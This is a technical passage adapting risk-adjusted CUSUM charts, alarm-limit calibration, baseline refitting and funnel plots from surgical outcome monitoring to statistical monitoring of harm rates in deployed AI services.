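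Hospitals also use a simpler chart, the variable life-adjusted display (VLAD), which plots the running difference between expected and observed deaths. A surgeon whose line stands at −3 has had three more deaths than the risk model predicted, which is much easier to understand than a CUSUM value of 2.1. O'Neill, Wigmore and Harrison (2015), in *Debate*, argued that general surgeons should use VLAD more because it is simple to construct and easy to interpret once the reader knows its limitations.

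The line has no floor, so a surgeon's earlier good results can mask later bad ones. The same could happen with an AI system. Suppose a service with 4.74 expected harms a week has half that number for 20 weeks, which is about 47 fewer than expected in total. If the harm rate then jumps to twice the reference rate, the line will take ten weeks to return to zero.

Adding a floor and a limit fixes this problem, but the choice of score still matters. Steiner and colleagues compared their CUSUM with one that used observed minus expected deaths as its score. They set both charts to have an average run length of 9,600 patients when performance was unchanged. When the odds of death doubled, their chart raised an alarm after 215 patients on average, and the other after 485. At about 1,000 operations a year, that is a difference of more than three months.

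The rare-harm formula helps explain the gap. With R = 2, the sum equals 0.693 × (observed − 1.44 × expected). A chart of observed minus expected harms subtracts only 1 for each expected harm, so under unchanged performance its sum has no downward drift and wanders upward by chance. It therefore needs a higher limit to avoid false alarms, which delays the detection of real increases. For the service with 100,000 requests a week in the later mix, it would take about 2.6 weeks to detect a doubling, compared with 1.4 weeks for the chart with R = 2 at the same false-alarm rate.

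Steiner and Woodall replied to O'Neill and colleagues by simulating the same four situations. They ran 10,000 CUSUM charts for each and took the VLAD results from the earlier paper. The table gives the share of charts that were beyond their limits at a particular patient.

| Simulated death rate | Patient | VLAD | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, as expected | 200 | 3% | 3% |
| 2% from the start, 1% expected | 25 | 8% | 1% |
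| 2% from the start, 1% expected | 200 | 21% | 32% |
| 10%, as expected, but with six deaths in a row just before patient 100 | 100 | 32% | 100% |
| 10%, as expected, then 12.5% after patient 100 | 200 | 7% | 12% |

The CUSUM did better overall, but the VLAD was more sensitive early on when performance was poor from the start. The 100 percent follows from the scoring, because each death in that simulation scores 0.60 and the limit was 3.4, so six deaths in a row always exceed it. All the simulated patients had the same risk, so the comparison doesn't test risk adjustment. Steiner also helped invent the chart he was defending. He and Woodall still recommend showing the VLAD to surgeons while a CUSUM runs in the background to raise the alarms.

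*Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) describes a single chart that plots observed minus expected events as a line and colors the stretches where a CUSUM signaled a change, red for deterioration and green for improvement. Each colored stretch runs from the last time the CUSUM was at zero to the alarm. The chart also gives the number of "potentially avoidable" events in each stretch, meaning those above the expected number.

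They built these charts from past records for 45 surgeons in Lyon, France. One digestive surgeon had 2.5 fewer serious complications than expected over 145 operations, but the CUSUM showed two periods of deterioration, one with about two excess complications and the other with about three, and three periods of improvement. Two of the improvements began around the surgeon's return from a holiday, although one surgeon's record is little evidence that rest was the cause.

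For an AI system, the same display would let a manager see an alarm and the number of excess harms together. That number needs careful interpretation because the chart picks out stretches with unusually many harms, so even a false alarm will come with some apparently avoidable ones. The display also doesn't show how close the sum is to its limit, and Cordier and colleagues acknowledge that users may see it as a black box.

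### Whether AI developers use these charts

A limited search of research papers found no AI developer that has published a risk-adjusted CUSUM of its harm rate, though developers may run such charts privately. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a free package that draws the chart from a fitted risk model and a chosen odds ratio, so lack of software is not an obstacle.

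Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that developers should use alarms of this general type to detect changes in refusals, unsafe responses and other behavior after release, but the paper has no data and doesn't discuss risk adjustment. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, propose a risk-adjusted CUSUM of how often clinicians disagree with an AI model that grades medical text, but they didn't run one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) runs a CUSUM on a language model, but uses it to find the point within a single answer where the model starts to make things up.

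In two experiments, researchers monitored an AI model's performance across many cases and made it decline by changing the cases. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used an unadjusted CUSUM to track the share of cancers that a model detected. After 100 batches of patients, the researchers added more patients from groups in which the model performed worse, including people aged 80 or over. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a few human labels with many machine labels to monitor a model that answered questions. The researchers introduced harder questions partway through, and the method kept false alarms below its target of 15 percent.

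Both methods are meant to detect such changes, and a hospital would want to know that its software had begun to miss more cancers. But the model was the same before and after the alarm. A risk-adjusted chart that correctly predicted the model's errors on the new cases would not have raised an alarm.

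## Setting the alarm limit while the mix keeps changing

The control limit of 4.5 used in the examples so far comes from heart surgery. A developer has to choose its own limit, and one that gives few false alarms with this month's traffic may give many with next month's.

### Trading false alarms against delay

A CUSUM chart that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, because several harms will occur close together by chance. Statisticians therefore judge a limit by its average run length, the mean number of cases before an alarm. They want a long average run length when performance is unchanged and a short one when it has worsened, but raising the limit lengthens both.

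With their limit of 4.5, Steiner and colleagues reported run lengths of 9,600 patients between false alarms and 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death. At about 1,000 operations a year, the first is about nine years and the second is 11 weeks. They point out that run length has no accepted standard like the 5 percent level in ordinary statistical tests.

The table shows the same trade-off for an AI service with 100,000 requests a week, the original traffic mix and a chart designed to detect a doubling (R = 2).

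| Control limit | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a doubling | Extra harms before that alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 weeks | 1.2 weeks | 6 |
| 4.5 | 74 weeks | 2.0 weeks | 10 |
| 6 | 6.6 years | 2.9 weeks | 14 |

If a chart gives too many false alarms, the developer can raise the limit. Each increase of 1.5 makes false alarms almost five times rarer but adds less than a week to the detection delay.

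In their study of newborn heart operations, Steiner and colleagues expressed the trade-off as "innocent doctors investigated" against excess deaths. At a limit of 2, they expected 0.73 needless investigations per 100 operations, and 1.57 excess deaths before the chart detected a doubling. They also gave an average run length of 460 patients, but that is inconsistent with the 0.73 because it implies only 0.22 needless investigations per 100 operations. A run length of about 140 fits both the 0.73 and their 51 percent chance of a false alarm within 100 operations.

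An average run length can also make a limit seem safer than it is. With an average of 74 weeks between false alarms, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 50 percent. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, suggest basing the limit on the probability of a false alarm over a fixed period instead, and consider 5 percent reasonable for most purposes. For the service in the table, 5 percent a year would require a limit of about 7.1, and the chart would take 3.4 weeks to detect a doubling.

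### Calculating the run length

The simplest way to find a run length is to simulate it:

1. Draw a request at random from the expected traffic mix and look up its predicted risk.
2. Decide at random, with that probability, whether it produces a harm.
3. Update the running sum, and repeat until it reaches the limit.
4. Record the number of requests, start again from zero, and average the results of many thousands of runs.

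The developer then raises or lowers the limit until the average is acceptable. To find the delay in detecting a doubling of the odds of harm, it repeats the simulation with those odds doubled in step 2. For Hubig and colleagues' version, it simulates many one-year runs, records the highest value in each, and sets the limit so that only 5 percent of those values exceed it.

Simulation is slow when false alarms are rare. The alternative is a Markov chain, which treats the chart as a system that moves at random among a fixed set of states. The developer divides the range from zero to the limit into many narrow intervals and calculates the probability Pᵢⱼ that the next case moves the sum from interval i to interval j. If Lᵢ is the average run length from interval i, then:

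Lᵢ = 1 + Σ Pᵢⱼ × Lⱼ

The 1 counts the next case, and the remaining terms give the average number of cases after it. A move past the limit adds nothing, because the run has ended. There is one equation for each interval, so a computer can solve for every Lᵢ at once. The Lᵢ for the interval at zero is the chart's average run length.

The result can be wrong if the intervals are too wide. Steiner and colleagues used a chain of 250 states. Wittenberg repeated the calculation with up to 80,000 states and checked it against 100 million simulated runs. For a limit of 4.5, the average run length was 7,388 patients instead of 9,600, so the surgeons could have expected a false alarm about every seven years.

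### Why risk adjustment leaves the false alarm rate unsettled

Risk adjustment scores each case fairly, but it doesn't make every case equally informative. A patient with a 2 percent risk of death almost always survives, which barely moves the sum. A patient with a 50 percent risk moves it substantially whether they survive or die. The sum is therefore more likely to cross the limit by chance over a thousand high-risk patients than over a thousand low-risk ones, even if the risk model is perfect and the surgeon hasn't changed.

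Wittenberg measured the effect for 102,771 invented patient mixes. He set the limit at 4.54, which gave an average run length of 7,500 patients for the mix in the first two years of the British heart data. Then he changed the mix. The table includes the patient mixes of two of the center's surgeons and two extreme mixes. Its last two columns show the limit that would restore a run length of 7,500, and the average delay at that limit after the odds of death double.

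| Patient mix | Average Parsonnet score | Run length at a limit of 4.54 | Limit that restores 7,500 | Delay at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented low-risk mix | 2.6 | 12,434 | 4.06 | 296 |
| Surgeon with the safest patients | 4.3 | 10,759 | 4.20 | 267 |
| First two years, all surgeons | 8.9 | 7,500 | 4.54 | 209 |
| Surgeon with the riskiest patients | 12.5 | 6,063 | 4.75 | 179 |
| Invented high-risk mix | 19.4 | 4,342 | 5.07 | 142 |

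Riskier patients shorten the run length, so they make false alarms more frequent. The paper's abstract wrongly gives a negative relationship between average risk and the number of false alarms. The high-risk mix in the table makes false alarms 73 percent more frequent, and according to the abstract, some changes of mix almost double them. Average risk affected the false alarm rate much more than the shape of the risk distribution did. In 2015, Tian and colleagues also found that riskier patients made false alarms more frequent, but they compared only five mixes, all from the same heart data.

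The center's actual mixes from 1994 to 1998 were less extreme and gave run lengths between 6,713 and 7,974, a change of about 10 percent at most. The effect also depends on how much individual risks differ. In the newborn data, Steiner and colleagues found that extreme changes of mix altered the run length substantially when they charted deaths, with risks from 1.8 to 46 percent, but much less when they charted deaths and near misses together, with risks from 19 to 52 percent. AI traffic has a wider range of risk than either, because an adversarial prompt in the running example is 100 times as risky as a routine English request.

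Wittenberg also shows one simulated run, chosen as an illustration, in which the patients become riskier after patient 200, the surgeon's performance doesn't change, and a false alarm follows at patient 349. With an average run length of 4,342, an alarm would come that soon in only about 3 percent of runs.

### Measuring time in expected harms

Under the rare-harm approximation, each harm adds ln R to the sum, whatever kind of request produced it, and the sum falls by R − 1 for every expected harm. If performance is unchanged, harms arrive at an average rate of one per expected harm. None of these three quantities depends on the mix, so the chart behaves identically for every mix if we measure time by the expected number of harms.

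With R = 2 and a limit of h, solving for the average run length gives, to a close approximation for limits of about 3 or more:

expected harms before a false alarm ≈ 4.10 × eʰ − 3.26 × h − 3.97

expected harms before an alarm after a doubling ≈ 2.59 × h − 1.96 + 2.06 × e⁻ʰ

At a limit of 4.5, these come to 351 and 9.7. The developer converts them to requests by dividing by the average risk per request.

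| | Original mix | Later mix |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harms per 100,000 requests | 4.74 | 7.08 |
| Expected harms before a false alarm | 351 | 351 |
| Requests before a false alarm | 7.4 million | 5.0 million |
| Weeks before a false alarm, at 100,000 requests a week | 74 | 50 |

The number of false alarms per request rises by 49 percent, the same as the increase in average risk, but the number per expected harm doesn't change.

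The simplification is less accurate for surgery. The run length of 7,388 patients corresponds to about 476 expected deaths, well above 351, partly because the death of a high-risk patient adds less to the sum. The simplification also assumes that the predicted risks are correct. A risk model that predicts too few harms will cause extra false alarms.

The choice of clock depends on what limits the developer. Keeping the limit at 4.5 makes sense if the aim is to balance needless investigations against harm, because the two then stay in proportion as traffic becomes riskier. A team that can investigate only one alarm a year needs a steady weekly alarm rate, so in the later mix it would have to raise the limit by about ln(1.49), or 0.4, to 4.9. The chart would then detect a doubling after 10.7 expected harms instead of 9.7, adding less than a day's delay.

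### Limits that follow the traffic

That correction works if the mix changes once and then stays the same. *Dynamic probability control limits for risk‐adjusted Bernoulli CUSUM charts* (Zhang and Woodall, 2015) proposed a limit that changes with every case, based on the risks of the cases that have arrived. It keeps the probability of a false alarm constant at each step, given that there has been none before.

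Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, set out a version that can take several cases at each step:

1. Choose the false alarm probability for one step, such as 1 in 200.
2. Start several thousand imaginary charts at zero.
3. At each step, take the predicted risks of the cases that have arrived. For every imaginary chart, generate random outcomes with those probabilities and update its sum.
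4. Set the limit at the value that only 1 in 200 of the imaginary charts exceeds. If the real chart exceeds it too, raise the alarm.
5. Discard the imaginary charts above the limit, replace them with copies drawn at random from the rest, and go on to the next step.

The method needs no forecast of the mix, because the imaginary charts receive the same sequence of risks as the real one. When Franck and colleagues tested it with 5,000 imaginary charts, the average run lengths were between 205 and 234 steps, close to the intended 200. In simulations for Zhang's 2015 dissertation on the method, errors in the fitted risk model still affected the false alarm rate, but less than with a fixed limit.

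The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. *racusum_limit_dpcl* (2019), a free function that calculates these limits, uses 100,000 imaginary charts by default. That is manageable for a surgeon with 200 patients a year, but AI harms are so rare that calculating a limit for every request is impractical. Allowing one false alarm in 7.4 million requests requires finding the value that one imaginary chart in 7.4 million exceeds. Even with 7.4 million charts, just enough to expect one above the limit, 100,000 requests a week would require 740 billion chart updates a week.

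Daily batches remove most of this work. One false alarm in 74 weeks is a daily probability of about 1 in 518, so about 190 of 100,000 simulated charts would exceed the limit each day. Each chart needs only one random number a day, a harm count drawn from a Poisson distribution (the usual choice for counts of rare, independent events) whose mean is the day's expected count. Hubig and colleagues warn that dynamic limits are also harder to interpret. A manager who sees the limit move every day may need to be told that it moves with the traffic and that nobody adjusts it by hand.

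### Batches, late labels and small services

How often to update the chart depends on how quickly it could detect a change. A service with 10 million requests a week needs a limit of about 9.1 to keep false alarms 74 weeks apart. With that limit, the chart would detect a doubling of the harm rate in less than eight hours. Daily updates could more than double that delay, so hourly updates are better. At 100,000 requests a week, detection takes two weeks, so daily updates are frequent enough.

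Late labels can undo the risk adjustment. Suppose human reviewers take two weeks to confirm a harm, but the developer adds each request's risk to the expected count immediately. If the traffic returns from the later mix to the original one, the expected count drops immediately to 4.74 a week, while confirmed harms from the riskier traffic keep arriving at 7.08 a week. For two weeks, the sum drifts upward by 0.17 a week, the same rate as on the unadjusted chart. When traffic becomes riskier, the same mismatch pushes the sum down and can hide a real decline in safety.

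The safest remedy is to wait until all of a day's labels are final before counting its actual and expected harms. This delays every detection by two weeks. A developer that can't wait could count part of the expected harms early. If reviewers normally confirm 60 percent of harms within a week, it would count 60 percent of the expected harms from week-old requests. But if reviewers fall behind, the system will look safer than it is.

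Late records can also arrive in the wrong order, which matters for a chart meant to detect clusters. Hubig and colleagues found that Bavarian hospitals often recorded the date of documentation instead of the date of treatment, and sometimes documented several patients at once. AI logs have exact times, so the developer should order harms by the time of the request, not the time of review.

Small services may have too few harms for any limit to work well. With 1,000 requests a week and a limit of 4.5, the chart would take about four years to detect a doubling. Hubig and colleagues had the same problem with hospitals that treated about seven patients a year. For one low-risk group, the simulation set the limit at zero, so the chart raised an alarm for every patient. Hubig and colleagues suggest combining several years of data and investigating serious cases individually.

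### The smallest rise worth detecting

Changing R changes the limit too. In the table, both charts have a false alarm every 74 weeks at 100,000 requests a week.

| Chart designed to detect | Control limit | Time to detect a 25% rise | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 25% rise (R = 1.25) | 2.5 | 12 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| A doubling (R = 2) | 4.5 | 15 weeks | 2.0 weeks |

The differences are modest. Steiner and colleagues likewise found that detection speed doesn't depend much on the R chosen. A developer unsure what size of change to look for loses little by choosing the lower R. However, Wittenberg found that a surgical chart designed for a smaller change is more sensitive to the patient mix, so its limit needs to be recalculated more often.

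### Restarting after an alarm or a release

After an alarm, the usual practice is to reset the sum to zero. Hubig and colleagues point out that this is appropriate only if someone has investigated and corrected the problem. If not, the developer can restart the sum partway to the limit, as Lucas and Crosier proposed in 1982. For the service with 100,000 requests a week, restarting at 2.25 instead of zero shortens the time to detect a doubling from 2.0 to 1.3 weeks, while the average time to the next false alarm falls only from 74 to 70 weeks.

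A new model version is also a good reason to start a chart with its sum partway to the alarm limit, since a sudden change is most likely at a release. The new chart should keep the old reference rates. But if the developer has only one chart and resets its sum to zero at each release, with releases every two weeks, a 25 percent rise that takes 12 weeks to detect will probably go unnoticed. To avoid this, the developer can start a separate chart for each version and keep another running across all releases without a reset, with both limits set a little higher to allow for the extra false alarms.

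## Keeping the risk model accurate and current

The run lengths so far assume that the risk model predicts the right number of harms. Its predictions can be wrong because it was fitted to too few harms (estimation error) or because conditions have changed since the reference period (staleness). A longer reference period reduces estimation error, but it doesn't help with staleness because it only adds more old data.

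### What a small baseline does to the chart

A service that expects 4.74 harms in 100,000 requests each week needs about 21 weeks to collect 100 reference harms. A count of 100 typically varies by about 10 through chance, so the expected count has a standard error of about 10 percent. Chance variation in the weekly counts averages out over time, but this error doesn't, because the chart uses the same reference rates every week. If the reference period contained 90 harms when its true average was 100, every later expected count will be 10 percent too low.

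The table shows the effect on the chart with R = 2 and a limit of 4.5.

| Expected count | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% too low | 37 weeks | 1.7 weeks |
| Correct | 74 weeks | 2.0 weeks |
| 10% too high | 147 weeks | 2.5 weeks |

About one baseline in six will be at least 10 percent too low, and another one in six at least 10 percent too high. The developer can't tell from the baseline alone whether it is too low, too high, or close to correct.

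Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, measured the problem in surgery. They treated the 6,994 British heart operations as the full population and drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes. From each sample they fitted a risk model and set a limit meant to give 1,000 patients between false alarms. With about 50 deaths in the sample, the true number of patients between false alarms ranged from 564 to 1,420. Its standard deviation was 132 patients with 50 deaths, 89 with 100 and 57 with 250, so halving the error takes about four times as many deaths.

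These figures probably understate the problem. In the last step of their procedure, Jones and Steiner calculated the run length with the true risk model, so sampling error seems to have affected the limit but not the patients' scores. A chart in actual use has to score patients with the estimated risks. This difference is why a 10 percent error doubles or halves the run length in the AI example but changes it by only about a tenth in Jones and Steiner's.

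They also found that most of the error came from uncertainty about the overall death rate. When they gave every patient the same risk, so the model had no individual effects to estimate, the standard deviation fell only from 89 to 80. This suggests that a developer with a small service would gain more from collecting more reference harms than from refining the risk model.

### How much bias a chart can tolerate

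Estimation error is a smaller problem for a large service. Ten weeks at 10 million requests a week give 4,740 reference harms and a standard error of about 1.5 percent. But other errors in the model matter more at that scale. With 708 expected harms a week, weekly chance variation is under 4 percent, so a 10 percent error in the model is almost three times as large. More traffic reduces chance variation but not the error in the model.

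How much risk-model error a chart can tolerate depends on R. As shown earlier, the sum on the rare-harm chart stops drifting down, on average, when the observed-to-expected ratio reaches (R − 1) / ln R. The ratio can reach this value because the system has become worse, or because the risk model predicts too few harms for a system that hasn't changed.

| R | Ratio at which the sum stops drifting down | Underestimate that produces this ratio by itself |
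|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.12 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 1.23 | 19% |
| 2 | 1.44 | 31% |

The bias causes extra false alarms well before that point. Suppose a service with 10 million requests a week sets its limit for one false alarm every 74 weeks. If its expected count is 10 percent too low, a chart with R = 2 will give a false alarm about every 12 weeks, and a chart with R = 1.25 will give one in less than 3 weeks. A low R slows detection only slightly, as the earlier comparison showed, but it is sensible only if the model is accurate to within a few percent.

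An overestimate has the opposite effect and is more dangerous. If the expected count is 10 percent too high, the chart with R = 1.25 drifts downward until true harm has risen by 23 percent instead of 12 percent. For the chart with R = 2, that threshold rises from 44 to 59 percent.

### Limits that allow for a small baseline

One response to estimation error is to raise the limit enough to be fairly sure of the intended run length. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, calculate how much to raise it with a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data already collected. Adapted to a risk model, their method works as follows:

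1. Fit the risk model to the reference data and calculate the ordinary limit.
2. Draw a new data set of the same size at random from the reference data, allowing the same case to appear more than once. Refit the model and calculate the limit that looks right from the new data.
3. Apply the refitted model to the original reference data and calculate the limit it really needs there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times, recording each time how far the limit from step 2 falls short of the one from step 3.
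5. Find the shortfall that only 10 percent of the repetitions exceed, and add it to the ordinary limit.

The chart should then have about a 90 percent chance of achieving at least the intended run length. In one of Gandy and Kvaløy's simulations, the ordinary limit came from 50 past measurements and was meant to give 100 observations between false alarms. Only about half the charts reached that target, and more than 20 percent had a run length below 50. With the adjusted limit, about 90 percent of charts reached the target, and they were only slightly slower to detect a real change.

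Their simulations used measurements that follow a bell curve, which contain more information per case than rare harms do. The table applies the same idea to the service with 100,000 requests a week, using a direct calculation instead of a bootstrap. Each limit has a 90 percent probability of giving an average of at least 74 weeks between false alarms.

| Harms in the reference period | Time to collect them | Limit | Time to detect a doubling, if the reference rates are right |
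|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 weeks | 5.7 | 2.7 weeks |
| 1,000 | 4 years | 4.8 | 2.2 weeks |
| Exact rates, for comparison | | 4.5 | 2.0 weeks |

Raising the limit delays detection by less than a week, which seems much better than waiting four years. *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (2016) also recommends adjusted limits, because it would take an impractically large amount of reference data to make the run lengths reliable without them. But the guarantee covers only false alarms. If the baseline happens to be too high, a higher limit delays detection even further.

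A developer can also shorten the wait by replaying the recorded requests through the reference version. Replaying the 21 weeks of traffic nine times would add about 900 harms, but it would require generating as many responses as the service normally does in 190 weeks. Replaying adds no new requests, so it can't correct for an unusual mix of requests within a stratum.

### When the model has the wrong form

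More data won't correct a wrong assumption in a model, such as the assumption that an attack in Hindi raises the odds of harm by the same factor as an attack in English. Tran, Kvaløy and Kørner (2025), in *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs*, simulated this kind of error for cancer patients. Their simulated population had about 3,750 new patients a year, whose risk of dying from the cancer changed in steps with the time since diagnosis. They then fitted a model to simulated data and set the alarm limit to give a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over five years.

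When the true risk changed in steps, the chance of a false alarm averaged 5.7 percent with a stepped model and 10.2 percent with a smooth one. The smooth model wasn't a safe choice even when the true risk followed a smooth curve. It did only slightly better than the stepped model, and both missed the target by more than the stepped model had when the true risk was stepped. Tran and colleagues suspect that their smoothing settings were the cause.

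The results varied a lot around these averages. With the correct form, the median chance was 4.3 percent, below the target, so some of the simulated data sets must have produced charts with far more false alarms than intended. These numbers are for cancer survival and don't transfer to AI, but the same error can occur in any risk model. The way to find it is to compare expected and observed harms within strata, as described earlier.

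### How a heart surgery score aged

The EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death after heart surgery, is a well-documented example of a model that became outdated. According to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, it was based on data that hospitals in eight European countries collected from 13,302 patients between September and December 1995. Many hospitals then used it for years to judge their results.

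In *Dynamic trends in cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2012) compared the predictions of its logistic version with actual deaths in the British and Irish heart surgery database. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the results for 317,292 operations between 2001 and 2011.

| | Average predicted risk | Actual deaths | Observed-to-expected ratio |
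|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the study | 5.6% | 4.1% | 0.73 |
| End of the study | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0.37 |

By the end, a hospital with twice the national death rate would have had a ratio of about 0.74 and looked much better than expected. A rare-harm chart with R = 2 and a model that overpredicted by this much would drift downward until harm had risen almost fourfold.

A check of ranking accuracy would have missed the problem, because ranking accuracy stayed between 79 and 85 percent throughout the study. Van Calster and colleagues give a similar example from American veterans' hospitals, where researchers used 2003 data to build models of kidney injury with several algorithms, including logistic regression and neural networks. Ranking accuracy stayed fairly stable until 2012, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk, so using a more sophisticated algorithm does not keep a model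 from becoming outdated.

Predicted risk rose partly because surgeons operated on older patients and did fewer simple bypass operations. Actual deaths fell, probably because anesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. If so, part of the fall in the ratio was real progress, and the EuroSCORE was still a fair measure of how much surgery had improved since 1995. But it was misleading for judging whether a hospital met the 2011 standard.

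In AI monitoring, the expected count is supposed to describe reference-period performance, so a risk model is stale when it no longer predicts what the reference version would do with today's requests. It isn't stale just because the current version does better or worse than it predicts. A developer can check for staleness by replaying today's requests through the reference version. Traffic seems to change enough to matter, since OpenAI's replay predictions had larger errors with chats from 2023 and 2024 than with recent ones.

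### Ways to update a model

Siregar, Nieboer and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for Updating a Risk Prediction Model for Cardiac Surgery*, review five methods of updating. Three of them differ mainly in how much of the old model they keep:

- Intercept recalibration changes only b₀, which raises or lowers the odds for every case by the same factor.
- Logistic recalibration also multiplies all the other effects by one common number, which corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough.
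- Model revision estimates some or all of the individual effects again.

A small amount of new data supports only a small update. With 100 new harms, a developer can estimate a new b₀ to within about 10 percent, but re-estimating all 34 coefficients in the earlier example would leave only about three harms per coefficient.

But changing b₀ alone assumes that every risk has changed by the same proportion. Hickey, Grant and colleagues found in a follow-up study, *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (2013), that the effect of an urgent operation was fairly stable over time, while poor function of the heart's main pumping chamber came to carry less risk than it did in the old model.

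*Dynamic clinical prediction models for cardiac surgery*, a conference talk by the same group (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013), compares several schedules for updating the model and concludes that leaving it unchanged is not an option. One schedule refits the model at fixed intervals, and another uses a rolling window of the latest two years. A third, dynamic regression, adjusts every coefficient a little each month as new data arrive.

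That advice is right for a doctor who wants to tell a patient their current risk. It is riskier for monitoring, because fitting the model to the current system's harms makes that system's performance the baseline.

### Frozen or rolling

Suppose a system's harm rate rises by 2 percent a month in every stratum. The table compares a frozen baseline with one refitted each month to the previous 12 months of data.

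| Months since the rise began | Ratio with the frozen baseline | Ratio with the rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| 24 | 1.61 | 1.13 |
| 60 | 3.28 | 1.13 |

After five years the harm rate has more than tripled, but the rolling ratio has stayed at 1.13. At that ratio, charts with R = 1.5 or R = 2 would still drift downward, and one with R = 1.25 would barely drift upward.

The same table also describes an unchanged system whose users' requests become 2 percent riskier each month in ways the labels don't capture. In that case, the system would wrongly appear to have become three times as dangerous when measured against the frozen baseline, and the rolling baseline would be closer to the truth. Live harm counts look the same in both situations, so no refitting schedule based on them alone can be right for both.

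### A rule for refitting

A workable rule is to keep both baselines and give them different jobs:

1. Freeze the reference rates and use them for any claim that the system is as safe as it was. Keep everything needed to reproduce them, including the model version, system prompt, safety filters, harm classifier and a sample of requests.
2. Refit a second risk model on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, and run its chart next to the first.
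3. Correct the frozen model only if replay or relabelling shows that the reference version would now produce a different number of harms.
4. Keep data from a period under alarm out of every refit.
5. Log each version of both models.

The second chart, which uses the refitted model, is useful when the system improves. Suppose a new filter halves the success rate of attacks in the original mix, which cuts weekly harms from 474 to 374. On the frozen chart, the harm rate for routine requests could rise by 36 percent before the ratio returned to 1.00. The refitted model would predict 374 harms, so the same rise would give a ratio of 1.27. Van Calster and colleagues describe a related problem in medicine, where a risk model prompts doctors to treat high-risk patients and the treatment can make the model's predictions wrong.

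For the third step, the developer can start with the stratum that requires the fewest replayed requests. Replaying the later week's 200,000 adversarial prompts would produce about 400 harms if the old rate still held, which is enough to measure the rate to within about 5 percent. The earlier check on a random million requests of all kinds is accurate only to within about 12 percent, so it can detect only large errors in the model.

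The fourth step follows Jones and Steiner, who suggest that hospitals with few past cases start monitoring early and keep updating the model, but only with data from periods when performance was acceptable. An alarm comes some time after the change that caused it, so the developer should leave out all data since the sum was last at zero. If an investigation finds that the alarm was false, the developer should put the data back. Otherwise the refits would systematically drop weeks that had many harms by chance, making the expected count too low.

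A chart with R = 2 can miss a 40 percent rise for a long time, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that performance was acceptable. Before a refit, the developer should also check the frozen ratio for the whole period that the new data cover. A service with 100,000 requests a week would have about 246 expected harms in a year. If its baseline had only 100 harms, the ratio would have to reach about 1.24 to be two standard errors above 1, so a small service could still build a moderate decline in performance into its new model without noticing.

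The log should record the dates of the data, the number of harms, the reason for the change and who approved it. It should also give the expected count for one fixed week under the old and new models. For example, the system produced 792 harms in the later week when the rate for other languages rose. If the expected count is 708 under the old model and 780 under a refitted one, the ratio falls from 1.12 to 1.02 even though the system has not changed. Recording both counts lets readers see that the improvement came from the refit.

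## Comparing harm rates across deployments

The methods so far compare one system with its own past. But a developer that supplies the same model to hundreds of customers, or runs it in several products and regions, may want to know which deployments need attention. The obvious approach is to calculate an observed-to-expected ratio for each deployment and rank the deployments by it.

### Why a league table misleads

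Suppose a model runs in 20 small deployments, each with 2 expected harms a quarter, and 5 large ones, each with 400. All 25 perform exactly at the reference rates. By chance, about three of the small deployments will have no harms, a ratio of observed to expected harms of 0, and about three will have four or more, a ratio of at least 2. The large deployments will mostly have ratios between 0.9 and 1.1. Small deployments will therefore rank both best and worst in the table, and they will probably be different ones next quarter.

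If a manager intervenes in the worst-ranked deployments, most of them will then improve whether or not the intervention did anything, an effect called regression to the mean.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists three things to check in comparative evidence: whether the comparators are fair, whether the evaluations have equivalent scope, and whether the differences are statistically significant. A ranking of deployments doesn't show any of these, and its ratios aren't strictly comparable if the deployments have different traffic mixes, as explained earlier.

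### The funnel plot

Spiegelhalter (2004), in *Funnel plots for comparing institutional performance*, recommended a different display. Each deployment is a dot, with its expected count on the horizontal axis and its observed-to-expected ratio on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the target ratio of 1. Around it are two curves that show how far chance alone would usually move a deployment whose true ratio is 1:

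approximate 95 percent limits = 1 ± 1.96 / √(expected count)

The curves narrow as the expected count grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. For the wider 99.8 percent limits, 3.09 replaces 1.96.

| Expected harms | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±62% | ±98% |
| 100 | ±20% | ±31% |
| 1,000 | ±6% | ±10% |

A ratio of 1.5 is unremarkable when 10 harms are expected, but it is strong evidence of a difference when 1,000 are expected. The plot doesn't rank the deployments, so none has to be listed as the worst.

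The target should come from the reference period. If the developer uses the current average of all deployments instead, a release that doubles the harm rate in every deployment will not move any dot relative to the target.

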